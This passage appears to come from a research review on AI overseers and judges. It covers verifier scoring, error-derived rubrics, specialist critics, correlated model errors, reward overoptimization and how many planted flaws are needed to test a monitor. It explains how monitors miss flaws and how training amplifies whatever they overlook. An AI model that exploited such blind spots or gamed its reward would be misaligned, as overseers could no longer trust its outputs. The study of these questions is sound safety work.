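The second design follows the shared-procedure view. The judge has a method for examining work, and the aids provide standards it may not know. Several earlier results support this. For example, safety judges improved once researchers explained new slang to them.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied one method to coding, robotics and medical tasks without training a judge for any of them. The prompt tells a language model which domain it is reviewing and lists criteria. The model then scores two attempts at the same task on a 20-point scale. Instead of taking only the score the model considers most likely, the method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each:

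expected score = p₁ × 1 + p₂ × 2 + … + p₂₀ × 20

Suppose a judge thinks one attempt has a 60% chance of deserving 14 and a 40% chance of deserving 15, while another has a 60% chance of deserving 14 and a 40% chance of deserving 13. An ordinary judge would give both 14, the most likely score. The new method can separate them because it uses their expected scores, 14.4 and 13.6. In one real comparison of two attempts to speed up a database query, an ordinary judge using a five-point scale tied them in 88 of 100 trials. The new method with a 20-point scale never tied them and chose correctly in 77 trials.

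The method also averages over repeated evaluations and separate criteria. For coding, the criteria were whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether the logs showed errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2 to 76.4% accuracy in comparisons between attempts, and all three together gave 78.3%.

The next table shows the results when the method chose among several attempts at each coding task. The last column shows them for a hypothetical perfect judge, which picks a successful attempt whenever there is one.

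| Benchmark | Average attempt | Attempt chosen by the method | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The method achieved 38% of the possible improvement on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. It raised the success rate on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, from 70.2% to 73.3%.

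These results support using one procedure across domains, but they don't show that one judge is reliable in all of them, because Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge code and a Qwen model to judge videos of robots. Choosing the best of five attempts is also easier than overseeing them. If all five contain a serious flaw, an overseer should reject them all, but this method still picks one.

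#### Rubrics made from a model's own mistakes

Someone has to write the criteria for each domain. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*. They collected wrong solutions in mathematics, coding and chemical engineering, and a language model summarised each one, compared it with the correct answer and described the mistakes that could have caused the failure. The resulting rubrics had about 250 entries each, and every entry has a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognising the mistake.

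To check a new solution, the judge picks the keywords that apply and goes through the entries under them. If any entry matches, it marks the solution incorrect. The rubrics improved the judge's accuracy by up to 11.6%, mainly because it caught more incorrect solutions, but it also rejected more correct ones.

The rule that a single match is enough makes false alarms likely. Imagine a judge that checks 20 entries, each with a 2% chance of wrongly matching a sound solution. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

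1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The judge would reject a third of the sound solutions even though each check correctly passes 98% of them. A longer rubric can catch more flaws and still make the overseer worse overall, so developers need to measure false alarms again whenever they add entries.

Despite this problem, the rubric worked well as a source of reward. Weir and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics with three kinds of reward and reported the best score each version reached during training.

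| Source of reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% |
| Judge without a rubric | 10.5% |
| Judge with the rubric | 15.2% |
| Known correct answers | 16.1% |

The rubric came from 200 incorrect solutions, while the training with known answers used about 1,400 problems. On software tasks, the rubric-trained model produced working patches more often, but solved only two of 80 tasks (2.5%). The method still needs some confirmed errors from each domain. For health advice, experts would have to supply or confirm them.

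#### A tool for what the judge overlooks

Simple tools can catch mistakes that a capable judge lets through. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged programs by reading them. When Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of one code-writing model, 66.9% of the model's answers were not valid Python, compared with 0.4% the first time. The judge approved 61% of the invalid answers, nearly all of which had an unmatched closing bracket.

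A person might also overlook a stray bracket in such a program or treat it as a typo, but it stops the program from running. Python's built-in syntax check finds the error almost instantly. With 128 attempts at each problem, the judge approved at least one answer for 96.4% of the problems, but only 66.5% had an approved answer that passed the syntax check. Fetanat could not establish why the answers deteriorated, so the study is not evidence that the model learned to fool the judge.

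Aids can also fail. A wrong reference answer can make a judge reject correct work, and a rubric can leave out the flaw that matters. The judge may not follow its instructions, as happened with many safety judges when Alloula and colleagues changed the rules. An aid helps only with flaws that someone anticipated or that lead the judge to look something up.

### Specialists and a router

If finding flaws depends mostly on subject knowledge, a developer should train a separate critic for each domain. CoRPO gives some support for this, since its mathematics critic did much worse on code than the code specialist. Separate critics also let developers improve flaw-finding in one domain without changing verdicts in another.

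*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) shows how much specialist training can improve a critic. The critic reads the full record of an AI agent's attempt to fix a software problem, including the files it edited and the commands it ran, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. It started as a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that approved almost everything and caught only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same problems and explained the difference. Hu and Chong trained the critic on those explanations, then used reinforcement learning on many more attempts, checking its verdicts against test results. After training, the critic caught 9,426 of the failures, or 64%, and wrongly rejected 15% of the successful attempts.

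Hu and Chong tested the critic only on code. A developer who wanted equally specialised critics of legal advice or essays would need thousands of confirmed successes and failures in each field. Narrow training is also not always better. In Lee and colleagues' tests across 14 fields, verifiers that gave only a score did much worse when trained on a single field than on all 14.

The router adds mistakes of its own. In an invented example, the right specialist catches 95% of flaws, the wrong one catches 50%, and the router chooses correctly 90% of the time:

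0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

A single judge that caught 92% in every domain would do better, unless the router chose correctly more than 93% of the time. Some work also belongs to several domains. A program that calculates children's doses may have no coding errors but still use an adult dose limit. A code specialist could approve it without a medical specialist ever reviewing it. Sending such work to both would help, but the router would first have to detect that the program needs a medical check.

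On current evidence, a single judge with aids is the best starting point. It uses the broad knowledge that large models already have and doesn't need skill learned from code to transfer without help. Specialists are worth adding where confirmed errors are plentiful and tests show they beat the general judge. None of the studies compares all three designs on the same work with the same budget, so this recommendation hasn't been tested directly.

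### Blind spots and what training does with them

The main drawback of relying on one overseer is that its weaknesses appear wherever developers use it. For example, K2's rubrics penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation, to stop the model from padding its answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the critic may therefore favour confident answers to ambiguous questions. This may do little harm when someone asks for a recipe, but a patient with unclear symptoms needs to know what the adviser is unsure about. A developer who used the same critic for medicine, law and finance would reward overconfidence in all three.

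Training makes the flaws an overseer misses more common, because it reinforces whatever the overseer approves. Suppose 1% of a model's replies contain a flaw that the overseer never catches, and these replies always earn a reward of 1, while all other replies earn 0.5 on average. If each round of training makes each kind of reply more common in proportion to its reward, the odds of a flawed reply double every round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, when 56% of replies have the flaw. After ten rounds, 91% do. Real training methods are more complicated, but they push in the same direction, so a flaw that was too rare to matter when the developer tested the overseer can end up in most of the model's replies.

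Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

One possible defence is to keep changing the overseer. K2's developers update their critic alongside the model it judges, and Motwani and colleagues changed their creative-writing rubric during training for a similar reason. But test results for one version of a critic may not hold for the next. *Reward Engine* (2026), which covers AI agents that use tools, instead freezes the reward while it is in use. Before that, it tests the reward against counterexamples and accepts a repair only after rechecking it on the cases collected so far. The test results then remain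 valid for the frozen judge, but the model in training may start to make mistakes that the test didn't cover. Developers can combine the two approaches by freezing the overseer for a limited period, collecting the model's new mistakes and testing again before the next period.

### Why a second opinion may add little

Another defence is to ask a second model. If two overseers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. When the misses are correlated, the chance is higher. With m as each overseer's miss rate and r as the correlation between their misses,

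chance that both miss a flaw = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

For m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives 5.5%, so the second overseer removes less than half of the misses. Asking the same model again helps even less. Kwok and colleagues found that 16 evaluations raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation but not shared bias, and they attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples.

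Goel and colleagues (2025) studied how alike models' mistakes are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 81% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time instead, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not just their final choices.

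Goel and colleagues report that LLM judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. When a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, the stronger model gained more if the two were less alike. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as capabilities improved, which suggests that better overseers may not be more independent.

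Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency among more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer made especially similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their developers differed.

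Most of this evidence concerns answering questions, and two models that give the same wrong answer might still notice different flaws in an essay. But an overseer that shares a writer's false belief about a medicine is likely to approve advice based on it. This risk applies to K2, whose critic is the same model as its writer. A developer should therefore measure how often two overseers miss the same planted flaws before counting the second as a safeguard. A syntax check, a database of ingredients or a pharmacist may be less accurate overall than another large model and still catch more of the flaws the first overseer misses.

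### How a pooled score hides a weak domain

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a judge catches 95% of flaws in code and 60% in advice. If 90% of the flaws in a test are in code, its overall recall is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Pooled recall can hide a judge's weakness in one domain. If 90% of flaws are in code and 10% are in advice, a judge that catches 95% of the flaws in code and 60% of those in advice has a pooled recall of 91.5%. Out of every 100 flaws, it misses 4.5 in code and 4 in advice, so advice accounts for nearly half of the misses with only a tenth of the flaws. Raising recall on code to 99% would raise pooled recall to 95.1%, but the judge would still miss 40% of the flaws in advice.

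Something similar happened with Hu and Chong's critic, even though it worked only on code. The test combined tasks from three sources. The table lists the critic's results for each, along with the accuracy of a judge that approves everything.

| Source of tasks | Accuracy | Accuracy if everything is approved | Failures caught | Successes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 62% | 68% | 52% | 33% | 0.5 |
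| SWE-Rebench | 78% | 65% | 77% | 21% | 1.5 |
| SWE-Smith | 82% | 66% | 61% | 8% | 1.7 |
| All | 78% | 66% | 64% | 15% | 1.4 |

On R2E-Gym, the critic was less accurate than a judge that approves everything, and it was poor at telling good work from bad. These tasks made up only 13% of the test, so they barely lowered the overall accuracy. Hu and Chong suggest that the critic may have had too little training data from this source. If results can vary this much within code, a score averaged over code, law and medicine is a poor guide to performance in any one of them.

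### How many planted flaws a test needs

Developers who want to show that an overseer misses fewer than 1% of the flaws in a domain would need to plant more than 100 flaws, even if the overseer catches every one. An overseer that independently misses each flaw with probability m catches all n of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, so one with a miss rate of 1% would still catch all 100 in 37% of such tests.

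To have 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the test must be long enough that an overseer with a miss rate of 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developer therefore needs 299 planted flaws, and the overseer must catch every one. In general, if an overseer catches all n flaws, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. If it misses one flaw, the test needs 473 flaws to support the same claim, and if it misses two, the test needs 628. The developer must fix the number in advance, because adding flaws until the result looks good would weaken the guarantee.

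An overseer needs a true miss rate far below the 1% standard to pass reliably. At 0.5%, it would catch all 299 flaws only 22% of the time, and at 0.1%, it would do so 74% of the time.

Each domain needs its own set of 299 flaws. If a developer spreads 300 flaws across domains in the proportions of the earlier example, only 30 will be in advice. Catching all 30 would show only that the miss rate there is below about 10%. An overseer that misses 5% of flaws in advice would have a 21% chance of catching all 30. A developer who wants 95% confidence in ten domains at once can allow each test a 0.5% chance of passing a bad overseer instead of 5%, which takes 528 flaws per domain.

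The test must also include sound work, to measure false alarms. If the overseer rejects 15 of 300 pieces of sound advice, the false-alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8%. A rejection of flawed work should count as a catch only if the critique identifies the planted flaw. Otherwise an overseer could get credit for rejecting dangerous advice because of its tone.

All these figures are valid only if the planted flaws resemble real ones and are independent of one another. Three hundred versions of the same wrong dose mostly test a single piece of knowledge. CriticGPT learned to ignore kinds of bug that were rare among its planted flaws, and the near-perfect recall on CRED came from papers with one error each. The test set should therefore include omissions, documents with several flaws, and mistakes the model made on its own. Developers also have to keep the test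 items out of the overseer's training data and add new ones as the model it judges changes.

### Testing where there is no answer key

Even in open-ended work, developers can plant some flaws, such as contradictions and wrong doses, and use them to put an upper limit on how often the overseer misses each kind. This method doesn't work for judgments such as whether an essay is dull or whether someone should leave their job.

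For the rest, developers can ask several experts to review the work separately before they see the overseer's critique. How often the experts agree shows how far they share a standard that the overseer can be tested against. The experts can then read the critique and say which objections they accept. Including some invented objections would show how readily they accept ones that only sound plausible.

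The overlap between two reviewers also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 real flaws in a set of reports, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first reviewer has found 20 of the second reviewer's 30, or two thirds. If that is also the first reviewer's recall for all flaws, the total is

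40 ÷ (20 ÷ 30) = 60

Together the reviewers have found 50 of an estimated 60 flaws, so about 10 remain. But this estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated. If the reports contain another 20 flaws that neither reviewer can detect, the reviewers' lists will be the same and the estimate will still be 60. Two language models with the same blind spots would therefore make the work look safer than it is, so at least one reviewer should be a person or a model shown to miss different flaws.

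For some tasks, such as judging forecasts or business plans, a developer can save the overseer's verdicts and later compare them with what happened. Outcomes are noisy evidence, since bad advice can turn out well, and they come too late to prevent the first mistakes.

If the miss rate is still unknown, the overseer can at least suggest possible flaws to a person, who can check them and discard the mistaken ones. Its approval should not be the only training signal, because training would then reward the model for every flaw the overseer misses.
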